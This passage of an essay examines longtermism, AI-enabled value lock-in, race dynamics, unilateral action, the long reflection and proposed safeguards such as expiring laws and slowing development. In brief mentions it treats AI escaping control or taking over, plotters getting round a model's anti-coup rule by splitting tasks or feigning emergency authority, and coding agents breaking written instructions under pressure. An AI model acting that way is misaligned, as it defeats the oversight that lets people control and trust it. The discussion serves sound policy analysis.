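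Deciding is harder when there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Suppose a government is considering whether to slow down its leading AI company. This could give researchers time to make AI safe, but it could also let a dictatorship overtake the company. Either effect might shape a lock-in. It would be odd to treat the two effects as equally likely just because nobody can say which is more likely.

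Mogensen developed the problem in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) for people who think that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Suppose the campaigners' confidence that they are pushing in the right direction is anywhere from 45% to 65%. The campaign's expected effect on the chance of the better outcome then ranges from a decrease of 3 in 100 million to an increase of 9 in 100 million. If the difference at stake is worth ten trillion lives, the expected effect ranges from 300,000 lives lost to 900,000 saved. A rival project that would definitely save 100 people today is then neither better nor worse than the campaign.

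The range is a bigger problem than a confidence of exactly 50%, which would let someone disregard the distant future and save the 100 people. Someone whose range includes 50% can't rank the two options, and adding another 100 people to the rival project wouldn't change that.

Tarsney's models assume precise probabilities, so they don't address this objection, and he leaves open whether longtermism would fare better or worse without that assumption. Defenders can reply that people have to choose anyway, and that someone forced to bet would settle on a particular number. But a number picked only because someone must choose might easily have been 48% instead of 52%, which would reverse the recommendation. The objection seems to stand for the most contested choices about AI, but it has less force against actions that would help in most of the scenarios people can imagine.

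### Asteroids and AI

Thorstad accepts that long-run effects can sometimes be predicted. His best example is a search for dangerous asteroids that the US Congress funded in the 1990s. It mapped around 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for about $70 million. Scientists knew roughly how often such asteroids hit the Earth (about once every 600,000 years) and how much damage they do. Extinction would also be permanent, and the only value judgement supporters had to make was whether humanity's survival would be good.

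Attempts to influence a lock-in have few of these advantages. Nobody has a record of past lock-ins to learn from, and the value of a society depends on many things, such as its freedom, wealth, health and treatment of minorities.

Thorstad also argues that the probability of a long-term effect usually falls quickly as the effect gets larger. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve with a typical size of ten lives, the chance of an effect of fifty lives or more is less than one in a million, and much larger effects are too unlikely to matter much. Defenders of the AI argument would reject the bell curve, because they expect most actions to have almost no lasting effect and a few to have an enormous one. Thorstad acknowledges that a bell curve isn't always the right model. The disagreement is therefore over whether lock-in is a real possibility, and past experience with ordinary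 policies can't settle that.

Tarsney's third point is that people can choose only from the options they know about. He imagines a book with precise instructions for key officials and mathematical proofs impressive enough to make them follow the advice. Some sequence of words would probably work, but nobody knows which. Similarly, there may be something a person could do this year to secure a good lock-in, but it is of no use to anyone who can't identify it.

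Thorstad has argued elsewhere that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, lock-in this century is less likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about AI risk make other causes, such as poverty, global health and climate change, relatively more attractive. But halving the chance of lock-in halves the expected gain from acting now, whereas losing confidence that our actions would make the outcome better rather than worse could eliminate that gain.

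### If everyone ends up agreeing

Early choices would also stop mattering if moral reflection eventually led everyone to the same values. A democracy and a dictatorship, for example, might end up as the same kind of society. Competition that always favours the same values would have a similar effect.

If values may converge whatever happens first, the campaign's gain falls in proportion to the probability that they will. A 50% chance of convergence cuts it from 6 to 3 in 100 million. The gain falls to zero only if convergence is certain, which is doubtful if rulers can refuse to reflect. If values converge only when people are free to reflect, early choices could decide whether people have that freedom.

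### Competing with states and firms

Governments and AI companies are already trying to shape the same outcome, with far more money than most donors. Thorstad's example is OpenAI. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, gave it at least $30 million in the hope of making the industry more careful. Many came to think OpenAI wasn't a strong advocate for safety, and in late 2023 their allies lost their seats on its board after a dispute. Thorstad adds that the money may have helped build dangerous AI. One case isn't enough to conclude that such efforts usually fail, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without their involvement.

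A small contribution can still matter when the rivals are large. Suppose two coalitions each spend $100 billion on shaping AI, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. Someone who gives $10 million to one side raises its chance by about 25 in a million. But if the other side responds by spending an extra $10 million, the gain disappears. States and firms that watch each other closely are likely to respond this way.

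### The same doubts about extinction

Some people call the quality of the future unpredictable but still want to stop an AI takeover for the future's sake. MacAskill replies that they are already judging between two futures that contain a civilisation. This is a good reply to anyone who says all such comparisons are hopeless, but it doesn't show that they are equally easy. A person could be 80% confident that human control would be better than AI control, but only 55% confident about which of two countries should dominate. By the formula, an equal shift in probability would then be worth six times as much in the first case, if the stakes were the same.

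MacAskill applies similar reasoning to extinction. In his Forethought essay he suggests that preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than people assume, because another civilisation might replace ours. The figure fits his rough estimates, since even odds of a new civilisation on Earth, and otherwise even odds of aliens, give a 75% chance of a replacement. If k is the value of a replacement compared with human civilisation, preventing extinction saves

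1 − 0.75 × k

of the value of humanity's future. A replacement as good as humanity (k = 1) leaves 25%, and one half as good leaves 62.5%. If the replacement were more than a third better than human civilisation, preventing extinction would make the distant future worse.

This changes the comparison between survival and trajectory change. Suppose again that a surviving human civilisation would produce 100 units of value and faces a 10% risk of extinction. With equally good replacements, cutting the risk to 9% adds only 0.25 units instead of one, while making the surviving future 1% better still adds 0.9. The improvement may still be harder to achieve than the cut in risk, and Tarsney expects replacements to appear no more than about once every million years.

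Extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people alive now, which is a strong reason to prevent it even if nobody can predict the long-run value of doing so.

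## How could seeking influence over the long-run future do harm?

If people can make good changes permanent, they can make bad ones permanent too. Believing the argument about lock-in can also change how people behave before anything is locked in. Someone who thinks the next decade will settle the next million years has a reason to hurry, act alone and override other people's objections, even if they only want the future to go well.

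### Racing for the lead

Suppose two countries are equally close to AGI, and whichever builds it first will set the terms of the future. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. A country that cuts its safety work while its rival stays careful wins 80% of the time, but its AI has a 20% chance of escaping control, which would ruin the future for everyone. If both cut safety work, each again has an even chance of winning, and the risk of losing control is still 20%.

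The table shows one country's expected score, depending on how it rates a safe victory by its rival. The country's own safe victory scores 100 and a ruined future scores zero.

| Score for the rival's victory | Both careful | Hurry while the rival is careful | Stay careful while the rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 64 | 20 | 40 |
| 70 | 85 | 78 | 65 | 68 |
| 90 | 95 | 82 | 78 | 76 |

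A country that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as ruin should hurry whatever the rival does. If both countries think this, both hurry, and each scores 40 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. If each country scores its rival's victory at 90, it should be careful whatever the other does. If each scores it at 70, it should be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too.

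Belief in lock-in tends to make a rival's victory look worse, because a rival that would have ruled for decades might now rule forever. But it can also make a rival's victory look better. Someone who thinks human futures are much more like each other than like a future run by escaped AI should rate a rival's victory fairly highly, and so has less reason to race.

American officials have described AI as a race whose winner sets the terms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) begins by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". It adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" (quoted in Asia Times). In the preamble, Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative (quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School). Mary Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence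 Action Plan* (2025) identifies the rival as China. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's transcript).

These statements promise standards, prosperity and military strength, which governments have long wanted. They don't show that anyone in power has accepted the argument about lock-in. But that argument would give a government that already wants to be unchallenged another reason to hurry, and its rivals another reason to fear it.

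Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned against racing but also supports export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. He told ChinaTalk that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that his worry was about the US and China being equally matched. There is a good argument for treating an even race, which is the case in the table, differently from one with a clear leader. A country two years ahead could use one year for safety work and still win, whereas a country one month ahead couldn't. However, this justifies seeking a lead only if the leader uses it for safety, and Vance's remark suggests that it might not.

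The rival may also respond. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step that it considers defensive, another sees it as aggression and arms itself, and both end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Export controls could slow China down but also convince its leaders that they have to catch up no matter what it takes.

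Amodei himself doesn't think the companies can settle this. He argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that commercial competition would make it harder to work on keeping AI under control, and he called for legislation (the essay is discussed in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Quartz read the essay as arguing that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

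Some people race to build powerful technologies because they assume that somebody will build them sooner or later. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp remark that if this were true, the world would already be locked in. They give weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. States can therefore give up a military technology, but this one was much easier to give up than AGI would be, because nobody expected control of the rain to bring lasting dominance.

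### Making a moral mistake permanent

The US Constitution, written in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred anyone from amending that clause before then. This protection expired as planned, but slavery itself continued until an amendment abolished it in 1865, after a civil war. If AI systems had enforced the compromises of 1787 and blocked every amendment, neither votes nor armies could have ended slavery.

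People usually recognise moral mistakes like this one only in hindsight, so nobody can now list today's mistakes and keep them out of a permanent constitution. Even a founder with a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions has only a 35% chance of being right on all ten.

Experts can't remove the uncertainty either. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Either some version of it is true and more than three-quarters of them have failed to accept it, or nearly a quarter have accepted a false theory.

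The best argument for locking in one's own values is that someone else may otherwise lock in worse ones. Suppose a founder thinks his values have a 60% chance of being right, and that a society left free to argue would have an 80% chance of eventually finding the right ones, unless a tyrant locked in bad values first. If the chance of such a tyrant is 10%, waiting leads to the right values 72% of the time, so the founder does better to wait. If it is 30%, waiting succeeds only 56% of the time, and he does better to lock in his own values. The two options are equal at 25%.

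So it can be right to act first, but only when the threat is serious and the founder is already fairly likely to be right. The founder makes both estimates, and one who is badly wrong about morality will probably overrate his own values and see anyone who disagrees as a tyrant. The calculation also leaves out the third option of stopping the tyrant without locking in anything else.

### When one person is enough

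In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any one member of a group can act for everyone.

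Suppose N people could each take some action that would in fact do harm, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65%. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action's harm is as large as a typical error, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that someone acts is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

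Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average estimate tends to become more accurate as the group grows, but whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which becomes less accurate.

Lock-in could easily create such situations. Suppose ten laboratories have each found a cheap way to make AI systems loyal to any goal. Publishing it could help everyone control their AI, or help a dictator build an army that never mutinies. If each laboratory decides for itself, the most optimistic of the ten determines whether the method becomes public.

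The same arithmetic applies when one party can block something good. If a treaty against permanent dictatorship needs ten governments to sign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 65% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence or hold a vote. In the example of ten people who each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the action only about once in 7,000 cases. People who can't communicate could consider how such a vote would go. They could also demand stronger evidence as the group gets larger, because a person's decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting.

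A large group of American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines in February 1975. The method is harder to use between countries, because if each government decides what its own laboratories may do, the most permissive government determines whether the research happens at all.

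As with identical AI judges, voting doesn't help if all ten laboratories rely on the same mistaken paper. In that case, the chance that at least one laboratory acts also falls towards each laboratory's individual chance of 10%.

Stuart Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions already contain the problem in most areas. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch the dangers. He thinks the problem is worst for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, which lack such safeguards, and that future AI belongs in all three groups. Lock-in adds to this concern because it would remove the later stages that usually catch mistakes.

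Critics point out that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people are already too reluctant to defy the groups they belong to.

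The argument is persuasive for most of life, but Schindler and Tubman rescued people from cruel systems without imposing a new system on everybody else. Ellsberg's leak did impose a risk on his country, but later governments could respond to it. A commenter on the post replied that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same about their inventions.

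The model also assumes that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. That is reasonable for releasing rabbits or publishing a method, but not for a contest over whose values become permanent, where everybody cares about who wins. Conformity therefore offers little help to two governments that each want to keep the other from winning.

### Treating the future as an emergency

Suppose an official believes that ten trillion future lives depend on keeping a rival movement out of power, and that imprisoning a million of its supporters would cut its chance of winning by one in a million. The expected gain is ten million lives. If he is only 52% confident that the movement's defeat would make the future better, the gain falls to 400,000 lives, and he might decide against imprisoning them. But if he thinks the future could hold a thousand times as many people, the gain rises to 400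 million. In this calculation, a large enough estimate of the future population can justify almost any cruelty, and the official makes that estimate himself.

Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's argument that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth far more than a billion lives. Bostrom was comparing charitable projects and didn't propose killing anyone, but Cremer and Kemp worry about what happens when people in power adopt this reasoning. They cite the philosophers Peter Singer and Phil Torres, who have criticised longtermism for implying that almost any action is justified if it improves humanity's chances of surviving to spread beyond the Earth. Cremer and Kemp don't accuse most longtermists of wanting this. They compare the danger to Stalin's use of communism to justify a brutal dictatorship, which Marx never intended.

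Governments have often kept powers they took in an emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it allowed the authorities to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and this arrangement outlasted the Cold War. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that, after accounting for a disaster's severity, more people died where governments used more emergency powers. This is some evidence that using emergency powers does harm, but governments that handle disasters badly for other reasons may also be more likely to use them.

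The proposals that Cremer and Kemp find most alarming come from Bostrom's work on the "vulnerable world", where he asked what would be needed if somebody invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default. His answer was worldwide real-time surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. In some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. The recommendation depends on such an invention being possible, but a ruler could cite the possibility without proving it. Cremer and Kemp also note that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

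Loyal AI systems make this danger more serious. A government that used emergency powers, granted to prevent lock-in, to take total control for one dangerous decade might reach MacAskill's escape velocity and cause lock-in itself.

### Choosing for everyone

Even a founder who made no mistakes would be deciding for people who had never agreed to it. Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who write about humanity's long-run future are especially unrepresentative of humanity. Most of the research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide much of the money. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, who favour using technology to go beyond human biology, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties.

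The survey is old and provides little information about the people who now work on AI. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, as the opponents of slavery were when they were a small minority, but they object to giving a tiny group privileged influence over everyone's fate while people disagree this much about values. This objection applies to the leaders of AI companies and governments as well as to philosophers.

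They want researchers to put proposals for reducing large risks to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would debate them and then approve or reject them. They expect this to produce better and fairer decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group solved problems more accurately than a more uniform group whose members were individually better. But that result came from mathematics and computer models, and it is a weaker guide to moral questions, where nobody can check the answer.

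A similar debate concerns who should choose the values of AI systems. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts having experts derive the rules from moral theory with asking the people affected. It reports an argument by Schuster and Kilov that none of the current proposals for asking the people affected is really democratic. For instance, a company could survey a million people and still decide for itself which answers to use.

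Even a perfect vote of everyone alive would leave most people out. If there will be ten trillion people in the future, today's eight billion amount to less than 0.1% of that number. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, arguing that the living have no right to bind those who come after them.

Every generation binds later ones to some extent, for example by choosing where to build cities or how much carbon to burn. No one can avoid this, so later generations' lack of consent can't by itself make an action wrong. The stronger complaint is that lock-in would take away their power to object and to repair the damage. People born under the US Constitution never agreed to it, but they can campaign to amend it.

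Later people's approval might not show that someone's influence over the long-run future was legitimate. A founder who could design his successors might make them approve of his constitution, then cite the approval of a trillion citizens as proof that it was legitimate. Their approval would be sincere, but it would only be evidence that his design had worked.

### Does it help to hold back?

If somebody else is about to permanently determine the future, people who stand aside also affect the result. This is an argument against the view that nobody should try to influence the long run at all. It is strongest when a specific rival is close to permanent power and has values that almost everyone would call terrible. It is a weak justification for seeking influence in general, since every rival can use it.

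People often justify acting by saying that someone else would do it anyway. In the example of ten people who can each act alone, one person's restraint lowers the chance that somebody acts only from 65% to 61%. But if somebody else will act, the tenth person's action adds nothing, and if nobody else will, the other nine have judged it to be a mistake. The excuse therefore fails for actions like releasing rabbits. It has some force in a race, where it matters who wins, but a company that joins for this reason also speeds up the race. Thorstad has a similar worry about the donations to OpenAI.

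Preventing others from taking control is different from taking control oneself. A law that stops any president from using AI soldiers against voters, including the president who signs it, reduces the danger of an AI-enabled coup without putting the people who wrote it in charge. The distinction is less clear when prevention requires superior force. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it recognises five states as entitled to have them, for now at least, and those five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. If a country dominated AI to stop anyone else from doing so, it would have the control it wanted to prevent. One test is whether a group would still support its plan if its rivals were going to enforce it.

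Finally, people can pursue long-run goals while refusing to lie, steal, or imprison their opponents, however large the expected benefit. Someone who accepts these limits doesn't make the official's calculation. Many people who cared deeply about the future have kept to such limits.

Promises are easiest to keep when there is little to gain by breaking them, and people who believe they could lock in the long-run future will think they have more to gain. A ruler who has sworn never to use emergency powers can decide that the current emergency is an exception. Limits are more reliable when other people, such as judges, journalists, rival parties and soldiers who may refuse an order, can enforce them. If AI systems replace the soldiers, those systems have to be trained to respect the limit, and someone other than the ruler has to be able to check that they were.

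## What should be fixed, and what kept open?

People have often been wrong about morality, so if AI could make values permanent, there is a reason to fix nothing yet. But a society that fixes nothing can lose its openness to the first group strong enough to end it. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. In passages that Hanson reproduces on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill argues that leaving everything alone wouldn't work, because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest.

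The rules MacAskill wants mostly govern how people argue and compete. They include some protection for free speech, room for political experiments, and perhaps international norms that stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. A reviewer in Prospect describes this as protecting "meta-values", which help a society improve its morality, rather than any single political, sexual or religious code.

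Some of these rules are more modest than others. A free-speech rule lets people decide for themselves whether eating meat is wrong, but a limit on a country's population requires someone who can make that country obey.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity at some point enter a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. It would come after humanity had greatly reduced the risk of destroying itself and before it settled the stars. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests that the reflection might last tens of thousands of years and that people might improve their own minds to help with the work. Other suggestions range from a few centuries to a million years.

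The case for waiting so long is that the delay would be short compared with the future that follows. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of debate would take up 0.001% of that time. It would be worth having if it made the rest of the future more than 0.001% better, as long as society survived the wait and could still act on the debate's conclusions. But people who lived during the debate would lose out, especially if it held back medicine or other useful technology.

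MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for a society that may not yet know its final goal but is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it (*Viatopia*, Forethought, 2026). He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still see that a good education would help. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, a low risk of catastrophe, a wide variety of possible futures, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Because of the stability requirement, the lock-in paradox applies here too.

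### Who would guard it?

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argued that more change is already irreversible in practice than the proposal allows for. Within a few decades, many small choices about where to live, what to buy or how many children to have add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thought a body with that much control would deserve to be called a world government.

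Hanson also doubted that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. Suppose ten blocs of countries must all agree to end it. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%. If centuries of stability have lowered each bloc's chance to 50%, the chance that all ten agree is about one in 1,000. In a 2022 review on Overcoming Bias of MacAskill's book, Hanson added that any central power able to protect deliberation and limit competition could impose permanent values itself, and that MacAskill hadn't considered this risk.

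The guardians could allow all ordinary change and forbid only changes that nobody could ever reverse. This would require a much less powerful government. But almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort, so somebody would have to decide which changes are too hard to reverse. Some bans would also be very hard to enforce. For example, few governments could fund Alzheimer's research while banning every treatment that let people live past 120.

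Another answer is to start with a short period of reflection and extend it only as long as people choose to. *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, an online post, applies the idea of lock-in escape velocity to reflection. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month. By the end of it, its leaders might see that they needed another month, and later several more. Or the country might invite every other country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates might adopt a temporary one for a year while they kept talking.

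A pause that all ten blocs must agree to renew reverses Hanson's veto, because any one of them can end it. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is an 89% chance that the pause will end at the first vote. A renewable pause is unlikely to last forever, but it may end too soon. A commenter on the post also pointed out that people who want rapid progress, whose support might be necessary, would be put off if they were told that a one-month pause might become a very long one.

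A third answer is to have no central guardian. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and sustain different ways of life. Separate powers might protect debate without any one of them controlling it. But they would compete, so they would face the evolutionary pressures that MacAskill wanted to limit.

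Part of the disagreement is about values. Hanson thinks a fiercely competitive world of emulations would contain much of what he values, while many supporters of the long reflection would consider that world a disaster. His objection is persuasive against a worldwide halt lasting centuries, but much weaker against a narrow pause that expires unless renewed, because such a pause gives nobody control over the rest of society.

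### Three aims and what they cost

People who want to avoid a bad lock-in may be trying to keep options open, fix a minimum that nobody may violate, or steer towards a particular good future. The differences are clear in the case of AI systems that might be able to suffer. In his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says he doesn't know what rights such systems should have. If they had the same rights as people, including votes, their numbers would soon give them nearly all political power. If people simply owned them, and they could suffer, that would be a terrible wrong to almost everyone who will ever live.

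Keeping options open might mean passing a law on AI rights that expires after 20 years, so that later generations could correct it when they knew more. But terrible options would stay open too, and any AI systems that suffered during those 20 years would have no guaranteed protection.

Fixing a minimum might mean permanently banning deliberate cruelty to AI systems while leaving everything else undecided. Other candidates are a list of basic human rights and a ban on certain weapons. A fixed minimum would rule out some of the worst futures, but nobody could correct a mistake in it, and something would have to enforce it. A ban on weapons that a few people could build in secret might require watching everyone. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* also warns that minimal norms could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in.

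Steering might mean deciding now how humans and AI systems should live together and making that decision permanent. This approach depends most on the decision being right. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like.

He does give one argument for steering, based on the idea that a very good future might require getting several things right at once. Suppose there are four such questions, and the future is worth 100 if people answer all of them correctly and nothing otherwise. If four separate groups each have a 60% chance of being right, the expected value is

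100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13

Now suppose one decision-maker answers all four questions, with only a 50% chance of being right on each, but gets them either all right or all wrong. The expected value is 50, so a single decision-maker can be better even if he is worse on every question. The advantage comes entirely from the assumption that his answers are perfectly correlated. If they were independent, the expected value would be about 6.

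MacAskill doesn't conclude that anyone should look for such a ruler. People who gain power may not use it as nobly as they expected to, and they are bad judges of who would use it responsibly, particularly when they choose themselves. He would rather aim for a good way of making decisions, because people using a somewhat mistaken method of moral reasoning might come to correct it, whereas a mistaken moral view tends to persist.

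Even keeping moral questions open isn't neutral. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values. The post objects that he pays little attention to conscience. People who believe God has already settled the most important moral questions would lose something under a permanent commitment to keep exploring them.

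### Preventing a permanent autocracy

MacAskill's first proposed measure aims to stop rulers from using AI to replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has ended past regimes. He suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse requests to help with a coup, and testing them for secret loyalties. Developers could limit even their senior executives' access to the systems. Governments could buy military AI from several companies and have more than one branch of government oversee it. For people already living under autocracies, he suggests communication tools that are hard to censor.

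Some developers have put rules like these in writing. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, and the company says that this applies to its own requests too. A plotter would then have to use another model or get round the rule. But Anthropic can rewrite the rule, and the constitution covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. A plotter could also divide a coup into tasks that look harmless, or claim to be the lawful government responding to an emergency. The coding agents that broke their written instructions under pressure show that a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

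Law could make such protections harder to remove. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei supported civil liberties legislation to prevent governments from abusing AI within democracies, and urged great caution about autonomous weapons and surveillance. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so it would restrain a company only while the company wanted to comply, and it does little to restrain a president.

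MacAskill also wants to stop autocracies from dominating the world, by keeping democracies ahead in AI or by making treaties. Keeping ahead could intensify the race, and a democracy that no longer needed its citizens' labour might become an autocracy after it had won. He therefore prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country. He points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them bargaining power until somebody can replace them.

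### Delaying the division of space

Whoever claims distant star systems first may keep them indefinitely, but space could also produce lock-in much sooner. The Sun emits about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of it could turn a brief technological lead into permanent economic superiority without fighting anyone. MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale settlement and resource extraction, either with a ban or by requiring many countries to approve each claim.

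Governments might find it easier to accept a restriction that took effect only later, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. But that may leave too little time to write detailed rules afterwards. If the space economy then doubled every six months while the Earth's stayed the same size, the two would be equal in just over three years. Countries would have to write any detailed rules before the restriction took effect, when most governments would still think the subject fanciful.

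Existing law gives little guidance. The main agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. The United States allows its companies to keep what they extract. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space, aren't binding. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Governments might accept such a clause because they would give up almost nothing today, but they might drop it once the claims became valuable.

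### Commitments that expire

AI could enforce a law indefinitely, so MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. He revives Jefferson's proposal of a fixed term, and adds that the term could be measured in computing done instead of years. If AI produced a century of progress in a few years, a 20-year law could still be in force long after the conditions its authors understood had changed.

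Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, shows how this can work. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which came into force in 1973. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But the negotiations took longer than the three years in the space example, and a country that is growing explosively has less reason to renegotiate.

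Expiry dates also remove good laws. Suppose a charter of rights needs renewal every 20 years and has a 95% chance of passing each time. After 14 renewals, or 280 years, it is slightly more likely to have lapsed than survived. So expiry dates suit matters that nobody yet understands, such as AI rights, better than protections people want to keep as a minimum. They also fail if a ruler controls the renewal.

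A term can be too long as well as too short. In 2025, Republicans in the US Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing so fast (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). The Senate removed the proposal.

### Slowing the intelligence explosion

Slowing the intelligence explosion would act on several causes of lock-in by limiting how far one group could get ahead and giving courts, parliaments and the public more time to respond. MacAskill thinks most leaders would want this, since an economy that doubled every six months would threaten anyone already in power. He also thinks China might let the United States go first in exchange for a guaranteed share of the benefits, because 80% of an enormous gain is better for most purposes than an 80% chance of all of it.

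Either side might cheat on an agreement to slow AI development, and software improvements are much harder to detect than new power stations. MacAskill hopes that spying would expose cheats quickly, so that each side could respond, giving both a reason to cooperate. In a slowdown under a single leader, that leader might also use the time to entrench itself.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case people needed them (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

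Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month.

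On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

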